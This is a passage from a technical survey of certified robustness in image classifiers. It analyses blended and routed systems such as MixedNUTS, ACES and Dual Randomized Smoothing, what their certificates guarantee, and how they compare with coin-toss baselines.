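The second comparison is the relevant one for smoothed models, since there is no reason to use the weaker certificate. The first only suggests what might happen with a network built to have a small Lipschitz constant, which neither paper tested. Bai and colleagues think smoothed models are poorly suited to blending because these models are often right with low confidence. Their formula is probably also a cause, since its looseness affects the blend but not the plain smoothed model. They computed the radii from plain averages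 over 10,000 noisy copies, apparently without the confidence bounds that CERTIFY uses, so the results are estimates.

### Why the robust model's confidence matters

Blending works best when the robust model has high confidence in its correct predictions and low confidence in its incorrect ones. Bai and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained network with 83.5% clean accuracy. They attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in a direction that increases the loss.

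| Robust model's prediction | Average margin | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, clean image | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Right, attacked image | 0.768 | 0.933 |

When α is about 0.73, the required margin is 0.38. About half of the robust model's mistakes on clean images have a smaller margin than this, so a confident accurate model can correct many of them. Most of the robust model's correct answers under attack have a margin far above 0.38, so the accurate model cannot overturn them.

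The accurate model does not have this property. Under the same attack, its accuracy was 0.1%, and its wrong answers had an average margin of 0.998. The certificate's worst case, where g puts all its probability on a wrong class, is therefore close to what happens in practice.

When α passed one half, the blend's accuracy under attack rose from near zero to more than 30%, as the margin condition would suggest. Clean accuracy fell only slowly as α increased further. These margins come from an attack, so they provide no certified guarantee.

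### A different weight for each input

The best α depends on the input, because the accurate model is usually better on clean images and the robust model is better on images altered to fool the accurate one. Bai and colleagues therefore train a mixing network that computes α(x) from the intermediate features of both models.

If no point lies within ε of two data inputs with different labels, some weight function α(x) provably makes the blend correct wherever at least one of the models is correct, on both clean and perturbed inputs. The proof sets α to 0 where the accurate model is right and to 1 elsewhere. The theorem shows that blending need not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that a network can learn the right weights, because the proof uses the true label to set them.

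If the weight varies with the input, an attacker can target it too. Suppose α(x) = 0.99 and h's margin is at least 0.1 throughout the ball. With a fixed weight, a margin of about 0.01 would be enough. But if a perturbation can lower α to 0.8, the required margin rises to 0.25, and the certificate computed with α(x) is no longer valid.

The remedy is to keep the mixing network's output, α, at or above a minimum α_min. The blend is then certified if h's margin stays above (1 − α_min)/α_min throughout the ball, whatever the attacker does to the mixing network. Bai and colleagues limited α to between 0.96 and 1 in their main CIFAR-10 system, which requires a margin of 0.042. Their two CIFAR-100 systems have lower limits of 0.84 and 0.815, which require margins of 0.19 and 0.23. The robust models in all three systems are adversarially trained and have no certificates, so these limits give no certified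 accuracy.

A fixed weight of α_min would give the same certificates. It would usually give higher clean accuracy too, because the accurate model would have as much influence as the range of α allows at every input. The mixing network therefore helps only under attack, unless someone proves a lower bound on α above α_min over the ball, much as ACE certifies its router's choice.

Using a mixing network instead of a fixed weight improves the blend's accuracy under attack somewhat. On CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy held at 90%, accuracy under PGD rose from 52.6% to up to 55.7%. How well the network resists an attack depends on its training. On CIFAR-100, when the network was trained on PGD attacks that had no access to its gradients, the blend had 40.0% accuracy under that attack but only 23.5% under AutoAttack. Training on attacks from AutoAttack raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.9%, still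 below the robust model's 37.0%.

### MixedNUTS

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) returns to a fixed α and instead adjusts the confidence of the robust model h. It first replaces the accurate model g's probabilities with 1 for its predicted class and 0 for all others. If g predicts class j and h predicts class y, the blend then returns y when h_y − h_j exceeds (1 − α)/α, and j otherwise. In effect, the robust model's confidence determines which prediction the blend returns, so a certificate for its margin also covers the switch between models.

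MixedNUTS then transforms the robust model's logits to widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers:

1. Rescale the logits for each input to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Add a constant c and apply a function that pushes low values towards zero.
3. Raise the results to a power p, keeping their signs.
4. Multiply by a constant s.

Clear winners gain confidence, while close contests lose it. The transformation almost never changes which class comes first.

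To choose c, p, s and α, Bai and colleagues attack the robust model once on 1,000 images and search a grid of 512 combinations. For the CIFAR datasets, they keep only the combinations for which 98.5% of the attacked images that the model still classifies correctly have a margin of at least (1 − α)/α. From these, they pick the combination that leaves the fewest clean images misclassified with a margin that large. The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, but the attack takes one to three hours on a graphics card.

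For CIFAR-100, the chosen weight was 0.986, which requires a margin of only 0.014. Half of the robust model's mistakes on clean images had margins below this limit, but blending reduced clean errors by only 32%, because the accurate model is sometimes wrong on the same images and a small margin over the runner-up is not enough if the correct class is ranked lower. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a blend without the transformation reached 77.6% clean accuracy and 39.9% accuracy under attack, while MixedNUTS reached 82.8% and 41.6%.

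Bai and colleagues note that their earlier certificates also apply to MixedNUTS, but this is true only if the margin condition uses the transformed probabilities. Raising logits to a high power can make the probabilities change faster with the input, so a Lipschitz constant or smoothing bound computed for the original model does not apply to the transformed model.

### Results under attack

The table compares each blend with its own robust model. The accuracies under attack come from versions of AutoAttack, with ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets. None of these figures is a certified accuracy.

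| Dataset and blend | Clean, robust model | Clean, blend | Under attack, robust model | Under attack, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixing network | 93.25% | 95.23% | 70.69% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 93.27% | 95.19% | 71.07% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, mixing network | 75.22% | 85.21% | 42.67% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 75.22% | 83.08% | 42.67% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 78.92% | 81.48% | 59.56% | 58.50% |

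The gains are largest on CIFAR-100, where the accurate model's clean accuracy of 91.38% leaves the most room for improvement. The mixing network gained 10.0 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.0 points under attack, while MixedNUTS gained 7.9 points and lost 0.9.

MixedNUTS is harder to attack than an ordinary network because the accurate model's all-or-nothing output has no useful gradient. Bai and colleagues therefore guided the attack with a smooth substitute that partly bypasses the logit transformation. The bypass lowered measured accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 from 42.97%, which is higher than the robust model's own accuracy, to 41.80%.

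### Blending mixtures of experts

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, apply the same blend to two mixture-of-experts networks, one accurate and one robust. Each contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that weights them for each input. The method then trains the two networks together, alternating between robust training of the robust one and ordinary training of the blend. This is meant to enlarge the robust network's margin, since the margin condition limits the certificate.

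Their certified radius adapts the Lipschitz formula by adding up the constants of the experts and the internal router. The formula requires the router's weights to change gradually with the input. In the main experiments, however, the router activates only the top expert, so its weights jump when the top expert changes. The formula therefore does not apply to these networks unless the same expert is proved to be active throughout the ball.

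The results under attack also overstate the blend's robustness. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.7, joint training raised clean accuracy from 89.8% to 92.3%, accuracy under PGD from 67.8% to 74.6%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 33.6% to 54.6%. But when Zhang and colleagues aimed AutoAttack at the accurate network alone, the blend's accuracy was only 14.3% before joint training and 45.6% after it. The attack on the whole blend could have used the same perturbations, so it evidently missed many that work. The true robust accuracy of the jointly trained blend is therefore at most 45.6%.

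## What the combined system guarantees to its user

The user of a deployed system sees one input, one label and perhaps a certificate, but doesn't know the correct label or whether someone altered the input before it arrived. Researchers who measure certified accuracy, by contrast, start from clean test images with known labels. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, call the researchers' use offline certification and the user's online certification.

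### What a certified answer shows

Let x be the original input, z the copy that the system receives, and ε the attacker's budget, which is the largest change the attacker can make. The certifier has to run on z, because the system never sees x. If a sound certifier certifies z with a radius of at least ε, then x lies inside the certified ball, so the system would have given the same answer at x. Mangal, Leino and colleagues prove this for any classifier with a sound certifier in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). The result applies to a routed or blended system if the certificate covers the whole combination.

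The certificate has to cover the change from the attacked input z back to the original input x. For symmetric distances such as ℓ2, this is the same as covering the change from x to z, but for text the two can differ. If an attacker can insert words, the certificate has to cover deletions, because deleting the inserted words recovers the original.

This guarantee covers only the answer, so z may still be an altered copy. Lorenz and colleagues overstate what an online certificate proves when they write that it "can guarantee that the input was not manipulated by an attacker".

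As with any certificate, the protected answer can be wrong, and often is. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) ran standard randomized smoothing on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. It certified 70.1% of images, but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly classified, so one in five certified labels was wrong. With a larger model at radius 0.25, three in ten were wrong.

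The budget is an assumption about the attacker, and a real attacker may exceed it. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents an attack that makes large but natural-looking changes to an image, so that a certified classifier returns a wrong label with a large radius. This certificate can be valid for the altered image, but the original image lies outside the certified ball. Whenever an attack changes the answer, any sound certificate for the altered input has a radius smaller than the distance between the original and altered inputs.

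### Answers without a certificate

Suppose x has a certified radius of at least ε, but the certifier fails on z. The answer is still protected because z lies in the ball around x, but the user cannot know this without seeing x.

For example, suppose a system on the number line predicts "cat" above 0 and "dog" below, with an exact certifier and ε = 1. The system certifies an original input at 1.5. If an attacker moves that input to 0.7, the system still predicts "cat" but can't certify it, because the boundary is less than 1 away. The user sees an uncertified "cat" and can't tell whether the original was the "cat" at 1.5 or a "dog" at −0.2.

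An original input keeps its visible certificate under every allowed change only if its own radius is at least 2ε. Certified accuracy at ε therefore measures how many correct answers are protected, and certified accuracy at 2ε measures how many of those are also sure to stay visibly certified. Horváth and colleagues' ensemble of ten consistency-trained networks certified 49.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 38.6% at radius 1.0. Ignoring sampling error, an attacker limited to changes of size 0.5 might remove the visible certificate from up to 10.8% of images but could not change the answers for those images.

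Attacks of this kind work on real networks. In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2022), Leino, Zhang and colleagues forced certified classifiers to reject inputs they would otherwise have classified correctly. Lorenz and colleagues planted a hidden trigger during training that makes certification fail whenever it appears in an input. Poisoning 1% of the training data lowered the share of inputs certified by up to 95 percentage points. If the system hands rejected inputs to a human or a slower program, an attacker can overload that fallback.

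In a routed system, the core network is a fallback whose answers come with no proof. But if the router sends an original input x to the core network, an attacker within the budget cannot perturb x into an input that receives a certificate of radius ε, because that certificate would also prove that the router sends x to the certification network.

A cautious user might act only on certified answers. The ACE system with 90.1% clean accuracy correctly classified and certified 27.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Even if all its wrong answers were also certified, this user would need another procedure for at least 62% of clean images. A user who accepts every answer gets 90.1% accuracy, but only if nobody attacks the system.

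### When the certifier is wrong

All these inferences fail if the certifier is unsound. In the cascade counterexample, an original at 1.2 gets the answer "dog". An attacker can move it to 0.5, where the cascade returns "cat" with a certificate for ε = 1. The user would then wrongly conclude from the certificate that the original also gets the answer "cat".

A sound method can also have an unsound implementation. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that a published Lipschitz-based certifier certified any input whose class scores were all equal. Such an input has a margin of zero and should not be certified. An attacker who knew the network's weights could search for an input with all scores at zero, and the program would certify it at any radius. Tobler et al. confirmed this on models for three image datasets.

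Rounding causes a subtler problem, because proofs use real numbers and computers store only a limited number of digits. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) searches for adversarial examples just inside the certified radius. When the attacker's distance was also computed with ordinary rounding, the search succeeded for more than 50% of random linear classifiers and 15% of the time on an MNIST network. It succeeded less often, but still sometimes, when the exact distance had to lie within the radius. The paper proposes fixing this with interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards.

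### Confidence over many inputs

At the usual failure probability of α = 0.001 per input, randomized smoothing is expected to issue at most 10 false certificates per 10,000 inputs. This limit depends on how many inputs the system processes, not on how many it certifies. If it certifies only 3,000 of the 10,000, an average of up to one certificate in 300 may be false.

The true number is probably much lower, because even when an unlucky sample makes the radius too large for the worst possible base classifier, the actual classifier may still be constant within it.

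A user who wants 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 results are valid can divide α by 10,000. This shrinks the radius only slightly, from 2.29 to about 2.27 when σ = 1 and the predicted class gets 99% of 100,000 votes. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α. ACES and Dual Randomized Smoothing already divide the allowed error between the router and the classifier, so routing does not raise the limit of 10.

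If the system draws fresh noise for each submission, an attacker who submits one input 1,000 times gets 1,000 chances of a false certificate.

### Which inputs the average covers

Certified accuracy is an average over a test set. Mangal and colleagues prove that it is also a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the budget, for inputs from the same distribution. The proof assumes that inputs with different correct labels lie at least 2ε apart and that changes within the budget never alter the correct label. Even then, the bound doesn't apply to particular groups of inputs. An average of 27.5% over ten equally common classes could mean 50% for five classes and 5% for the other five.

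Measured certified accuracy differs greatly between classes. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared overall certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of the worst class, using single smoothed networks.

| Training | σ | Radius | Overall | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 42.8% | 20% |
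| Gaussian noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 23.4% | 2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 22% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 1.0 | 31.0% | 2% |

At radius 1.0, SmoothAdv certified 7.6 percentage points more images overall but no more in the worst class. Each class had only 50 test images, so one image is 2% of a class, and picking the lowest of ten noisy figures exaggerates the gap somewhat. Still, the pattern agrees with other work. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports high certified error for cats and dogs and low error for cars and ships. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* shows in theory that smoothing can make class accuracies differ drastically, even if training includes the noise.

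Jin and colleagues reduced the gap by fine-tuning with a penalty on the confusions between classes that contribute most to the worst class's error. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, certified accuracy in the worst class rose from 32% to 42%, while overall certified accuracy stayed at 60.0%.

Routing may well make coverage more uneven, since the router is designed to send easy inputs to the certification network. If it rarely sends images of cats there, few of them can be certified, even if the system's average certified accuracy is high.

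The average also applies only to the trained network it was measured on. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. All had about 99.5% clean accuracy, but a strong verifier could certify an average of 54.3% of 100 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the ten networks. These networks had ordinary training; certified training seems to give steadier results. Among the smoothed networks that Horváth and colleagues trained with different seeds, the standard deviation was below one point. A user should still measure the network that will run.

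### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. Their first theorem states that both correct and incorrect labels can be certified, so a certificate does not show whether anyone attacked the input. They give the example of a useless classifier that can certify every input because it always returns the same class with probability 0.75.

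The theorem is correct, but the user may not need to know whether an attack took place. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays the same if the certificate covers the attacker's known budget. They also say that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable, actionable information. This seems backwards, because a missing certificate proves nothing, while a large enough one guarantees that the attack has not changed the label.

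Their stronger objection is that users rarely know the budget, or even the right way to measure it. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. Rotating an image slightly can move it far outside either ball. Certified radii can also help an attacker by showing where no adversarial example exists, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing the radii only to trusted users.

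They warn that certificates may amount to "security theater" if the word "guarantee" leads people to neglect other protections. They accept that partial protection is still an improvement, but expect complacency to outweigh it. They base this on an analogy with differential privacy and offer no study of people who use certificates. The overstatement by Lorenz and colleagues lends the warning some support, since it shows that even specialists can describe a certificate as proof that nobody altered the input.

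Mangal and colleagues had argued the opposite two years earlier. They regard resistance to small ℓp changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and certification as a way out of the cycle in which new attacks keep breaking new defenses. The two papers agree on most of the mathematics but differ on how useful a guarantee is when it covers only part of what an attacker can do.

Mangal and colleagues also consider smoothing too slow for online certification and recommend Lipschitz-based certificates instead. This is a serious obstacle for systems such as ACES, which must run the full sampling procedure on every input to give the user a guarantee.

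### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce this cost by weakening the guarantee. Their proxy certificate, ProxC, adds noise to the input once and approves the label if the network's score for it exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold takes three steps:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive, and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
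2. Add noise to each image once and record the network's score for its label.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the images that the full certificate rejected.

If the proxy approves k of these rejected images out of n images in total, the condition is

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where α is now the tolerated rate of false approvals, usually 5%. The right-hand side is below α because an attacker who moves the input by r can make approval more likely. For r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 it is 1.6%, so with 400 images k can be at most five.

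The resulting guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs. On average, at most 5% of future inputs, each possibly altered by up to r, will have a changed answer and still be approved. Over 10,000 inputs, this allows up to 500 false approvals, compared with 10 false certificates under ordinary smoothing at α = 0.001. The errors may also be concentrated. For example, the guarantee would still hold if the proxy wrongly approved every input in a class that made up 5% of all inputs.

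On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy approved 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing. It needed 51 network evaluations per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those served only to find the label. At radius 0.5 it approved 29.0%, compared with 54.7%. The measured rate of false approvals at these radii was 2.3% or less.

That rate varied by class on CIFAR-10. Zargarbashi and colleagues counted an approval as false whenever the full certificate rejected the image, which overstates the number of answers an attacker could change. By this count, about 12% of approvals for cats and deer were false at radius 0.12, compared with 3.8% for ships.

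The guarantee also requires the original inputs to resemble the images used to set the threshold, and the attacker must not know the noise in advance. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy to audit large datasets, monitor robustness or decide when to run the full certificate. In the last case, the system runs full smoothing only on inputs that the proxy rejects, which took 829 evaluations per image at radius 0.14. Certificates from the full procedure hold for each input, but the proxy's approvals have only the average guarantee. A user would need to know which guarantee an answer has to decide how far to trust it.

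## How far these systems move the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy

A system can have valid certificates and still be no more accurate than a simpler one. Two tests help to judge a routed system. One compares its router with a coin toss between the same two models, and the other compares the whole system with the best single model at each radius.

A coin toss already gives a valid certified system. For each input, it uses the certification network with probability q and the core network otherwise. No perturbation can change the toss, because the toss doesn't depend on the input, so the certification network's own certificate is enough. Let C_cert and C_core be the two networks' clean accuracies, and let A be the certified accuracy of the certification network at some radius. The random system then has

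clean accuracy = q · C_cert + (1 − q) · C_core,

certified accuracy = q · A.

As q goes from 0 to 1, these results move along a straight line between those of the two networks. A useful router has to do clearly better than this line.

### ACES against a coin toss

In the main ImageNet experiment, Horváth and colleagues paired a smoothed 50-layer network with an ordinary EfficientNet-B7. The ordinary network classified 83.4% of clean images correctly and certified none. The smoothed one, at σ = 0.5, classified 57.2% correctly and certified 42.2% at radius 1.0. Choosing between the two at random would give 80.0% clean accuracy if the smoothed network were chosen with probability (83.4 − 80.0)/(83.4 − 57.2), or 13%, and certified accuracy would then be 5.5%. At the same clean accuracy, ACES certified 28.2%.

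| Entropy threshold θ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.0, coin toss | Certified at 1.0, ACES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 5.5% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 12.9% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 23.5% | 39.2% |
| 0.4 | 62.4% | 33.8% | 40.2% |

With 500 test images, the standard error of a figure like 28.2% is about two points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. At θ = 0.1, ACES keeps 87% of the ordinary network's advantage in clean accuracy and 67% of the smoothed network's certificates. If a coin toss chose between the two networks, these shares would always add up to 100%, while a perfect router would keep 100% of each.

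The result holds for other noise levels and for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet rows below use consistency training and the CIFAR-10 row uses Gaussian training.

| Dataset, noise and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified, coin toss | Certified, ACES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25, r = 0.5 | 80.4% | 8.3% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0, r = 2.0 | 78.4% | 3.2% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25, r = 0.5 | 94.6% | 8.9% | 29.6% |

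A system can gain some certified accuracy while losing almost no clean accuracy. With a SmoothAdv certification network at σ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, ACES correctly classified only one fewer ImageNet image than the core network, and it certified 16.4% at radius 1.0.

The larger core network is only part of the reason for these gains. At a given clean accuracy, ACES also had a higher average certified radius (ACR) than individual smoothed networks when its core was another 50-layer network.

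In the ACES tables, only the columns for radius 0.25 and above describe certified answers. The radius 0 column counts correct answers from the core network, so it shows a certified accuracy of 83.4% at θ = 0, even though the system never issues a certificate at that setting. At θ = 0.1, the reported accuracy drops from 80.0% at radius 0 to 33.6% at radius 0.25.

ACES also compares well with single networks of the same size when clean accuracy matters. The smoothed 50-layer network with the highest clean accuracy (68.8%) certified 58.4% of images at radius 0.25, 49.0% at 0.5 and 37.8% at 0.75. One ACES system reached 71.2% clean accuracy and certified 57.0%, 52.2% and 47.0% at the same radii. If clean accuracy doesn't matter, a single network is always at least as good, because routing cannot certify any image that the certification network doesn't certify on its own.

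The headline comparison by Horváth and colleagues is less informative. They report 15.8 points more clean accuracy than a single network at the same ACR. The single network uses σ = 0.5, whereas the certification network inside ACES uses σ = 1.0. The closest threshold in their tables shows how different the two systems are:

| System | Clean | ACR | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
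|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, σ = 0.5 | 57.2% | 0.800 | 48.8% | 42.2% | 34.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ACES, σ = 1.0, θ = 0.4 | 72.8% | 0.800 | 31.0% | 28.2% | 23.8% | 20.2% | 14.0% |

ACES certifies far fewer images at radii up to 1.5 and makes up for it with very large radii on a few easy images. A user who needs protection at radius 1.0 would lose a third of the certificates. The comparisons at a fixed radius are better evidence that the router helps.

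Changing the noise level of a single trained network can also trade accuracy for robustness. Horváth and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with noise levels from 0 to 1.5. The networks came close to ACES only near their training noise level, so covering the whole range this way would take many separately trained networks.

### ACE and a single-network rival

For deterministic certificates, Müller and colleagues report 90.1% clean and 27.5% certified accuracy with ACE on CIFAR-10, for ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255. A rough baseline is to choose at random between an ordinary network with 97.25% clean accuracy, which Bai and colleagues used in their blends, and the single residual network that Wong and colleagues published in 2018, with 68.3% clean and 53.9% certified accuracy. If the choice is weighted to give 90.1% clean accuracy, the certified accuracy is about 13%. ACE certifies about twice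 as much, but its own certification network was probably better than the 2018 one, and using it would raise the baseline.

A single network can also be trained for a compromise between clean and certified accuracy. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) proposes ACERT, which gives each training image its own perturbation size ε. Ordinary certified training uses the same ε for every image, including images on which the network cannot be robust at that size. Training for robustness on those images lowers clean accuracy and gains few certificates.

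ACERT uses interval bounds and treats each image as follows:

1. Compute the lower bound on the correct class's margin as a function of ε. The bound falls as ε grows.
2. Find the ε at which the bound reaches zero. This is the image's current certified radius. A standard root-finding algorithm usually needs two to four steps.
3. Cap the radius at a chosen maximum, and train on the worst-case scores at that radius.

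A training step that raises the margin bound at this point also raises the certified radius. If the network misclassifies the image, the radius is zero and only the ordinary loss remains, so the network first learns to classify the image correctly. Each training step takes about 3.3 times as long as in FastIBP, the baseline method.

Nurlanov and colleagues measure robustness by the average certified radius (ACR) as a percentage of the maximum radius, which is 8.8/255 for CIFAR-10. Because the radius is capped, a few easy images cannot dominate the average the way they can in papers on randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10, at 75% clean accuracy, ACERT reached 18% and FastIBP 9%. On TinyImageNet, at 38% clean accuracy, they reached 14% and 7%.

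ACERT's advantage over FastIBP is much smaller at the settings with the best combined score. With its usual loss, FastIBP had 48.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an ACR of 41.2%. Mixing in more of the ordinary loss raised its clean accuracy to 62.8% and left the ACR at 40.7%. ACERT's best setting had 64.6% clean accuracy and an ACR of 41.2%. Changing the mix of losses in FastIBP therefore gives most of ACERT's improvement over the usual baseline.

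The experiments do not include ACE, but their results can be compared with choosing at random between two networks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network of the same design had 91.8% clean accuracy and essentially no certified radius. Choosing at random between it and ACERT's best network, in proportions that give 75% overall clean accuracy, yields an ACR of about 25%, compared with 18% for the single network trained for this level of accuracy. On TinyImageNet, random choice yields about 13%, slightly less than ACERT's 14%.

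The straight line is already hard for a single network to beat on CIFAR-10, and a good router does better than the line. The coin leaves many inputs with no protection, which the average doesn't show, whereas a single network may give more of them a small radius. The two approaches can also be combined, and Nurlanov and colleagues suggest using networks like theirs inside systems such as ACE.

### Dual Randomized Smoothing against fixed noise

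Dual Randomized Smoothing routes among noise levels, so the natural comparison is the same classifier with one fixed σ. Sun and colleagues use the diffusion-based design that Carlini and colleagues published in 2023.

For each radius, the table gives the best of three fixed noise levels on CIFAR-10. The fixed-noise models are all "off the shelf", meaning that the classifier had no extra training for the task.

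| Radius | Best fixed σ | Dual, off the shelf | Multiscale, fine-tuned | Dual, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.61% (σ = 0.25) | 68.34% | 76.51% | 70.53% |
| 0.5 | 57.02% (σ = 0.25) | 41.28% | 39.15% | 45.27% |
| 0.75 | 38.20% (σ = 0.5) | 29.01% | 28.46% | 34.15% |
| 1.25 | 19.54% (σ = 0.5) | 12.73% | 15.95% | 17.84% |
| 1.75 | 7.32% (σ = 1.0) | 4.73% | 7.91% | 8.83% |
| 2.0 | 4.89% (σ = 1.0) | 3.54% | 5.31% | 6.65% |
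| 2.5 | 2.15% (σ = 1.0) | 1.83% | 2.34% | 3.14% |

With the same off-the-shelf classifier, Dual Randomized Smoothing is less accurate than the best fixed σ at every radius in the table. After fine-tuning it is more accurate from radius 1.75 upwards, but the fixed-σ models in that comparison were not fine-tuned. Carlini and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning helps fixed-noise models too, so part of this lead might disappear if both were fine-tuned.

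Sun and colleagues emphasize their relative gains in certified accuracy over Jeong and Shin's multiscale cascade, which are 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, or 6.1 and 5.7 percentage points. The cascade has 6.0 points more clean accuracy. That advantage may be larger, since Jeong and Shin themselves reported 79.6% clean accuracy for a fine-tuned cascade with the same three noise levels.

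The ImageNet results leave even less doubt about fixed noise:

| Radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Dual, off the shelf | Multiscale, fine-tuned | Dual, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 67.8% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 54.6% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 15.6% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

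Here the better fixed-noise model beats Dual Randomized Smoothing at every listed radius, even after fine-tuning. The cascade slightly exceeds both fixed models at radii 0 and 2.0, and at 2.0 it certifies 8.2 percentage points more than Dual Randomized Smoothing. At the three radii in between, Sun and colleagues report that Dual Randomized Smoothing improves on the cascade by a relative 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1%, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points.

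Losing to the best fixed model at each radius is only a partial failure, because no single model achieves all those results and a user would have to know in advance which radius matters. A fairer comparison is with one fixed model used at all radii, and σ = 0.5 is the strongest candidate. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned Dual system is between 0.4 and 4.4 points below this model at radii up to 1.5, but it certifies 17.0% at radius 2.0, where the fixed model certifies nothing. On CIFAR-10, it is between 1.7 and 4.2 points below at the listed radii up to 1.25 and gains 8.8% at radius 1.75. The benefit is a single system that still works at large radii, though it needs some extra computation.

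### A coin toss between noise levels

The noise level σ can also be chosen by a coin flip. Sun and colleagues tested a version of their system with only two noise levels, 0.25 and 1.0, and the same off-the-shelf classifier, so it can be compared exactly with a coin flip. The table uses a coin weighted so that both systems have the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Radius | Fixed σ = 0.25 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Coin toss | Dual |
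|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 48.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 32.2% | 45.6% | 40.6% |
| 0.75 | 35.3% | 25.2% | 30.6% | 26.9% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 19.3% | 8.9% | 17.2% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 10.3% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 4.7% |

From radius 1.0 upwards, the router's certified accuracy is roughly twice the coin's. The router keeps about 90% or more of the σ = 1.0 model's certificates at these radii, and its clean accuracy is 20.8 points higher than that model's. At radii 0.5 and 0.75, the coin has higher certified accuracy than the router because its choice is constant everywhere, while the noise estimator's choice may change within the radius and cancel the classifier's certificates.

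The pattern is the same on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and 1.0. At equal clean accuracy (67.8%), choosing between the two noise levels with a coin gives a certified accuracy of 47.0% at radius 1.0, compared with 40.4% for the off-the-shelf Dual system. At radius 2.0, certified accuracy is 8.6% with the coin and 15.6% with the Dual system.

ACES does not have this weakness at any setting in the tables above, probably because its task is easier. Its router only has to recognize images on which the certification network is confident, and these are mostly images that the network can certify anyway. The noise estimator has to choose between options that often give similar radii, so many images lie near one of its decision boundaries.

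### Do the gains survive stronger components?

The smoothed networks in ACES are weak by current standards. In the ImageNet table, a single newer model with fixed noise of σ = 0.5 has 74.4% clean accuracy and certifies 52.4% at radius 1.0. ACES has 75.4% clean accuracy and certifies 35.8% at the same radius, 16.6 points less. The newer model is much larger, with 552 million parameters in the denoiser and 305 million in the classifier, so the comparison provides little evidence about the router itself.

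A router can recover less clean accuracy when the certified model is stronger. In ACES, the clean accuracies of the core and certification networks differed by 26.2 points. Replacing the certification network with the newer model, while keeping the same core network, would reduce the difference to 9.0 points.

Better components since 2022 have improved the trade-off more than the ACES router did, judging by what a coin toss could achieve in the router's place. With the original core network and the newer smoothed model, a coin toss would certify 46.6% at radius 1.0 with 75.4% clean accuracy, well above ACES. At 80.0% clean accuracy, it would certify 19.8%, still below the 28.2% of ACES. With a better core network as well, for example the best ordinary ImageNet model in *VanillaBench* (91.0% clean accuracy), it would certify 34.7% at the same 80.0%.

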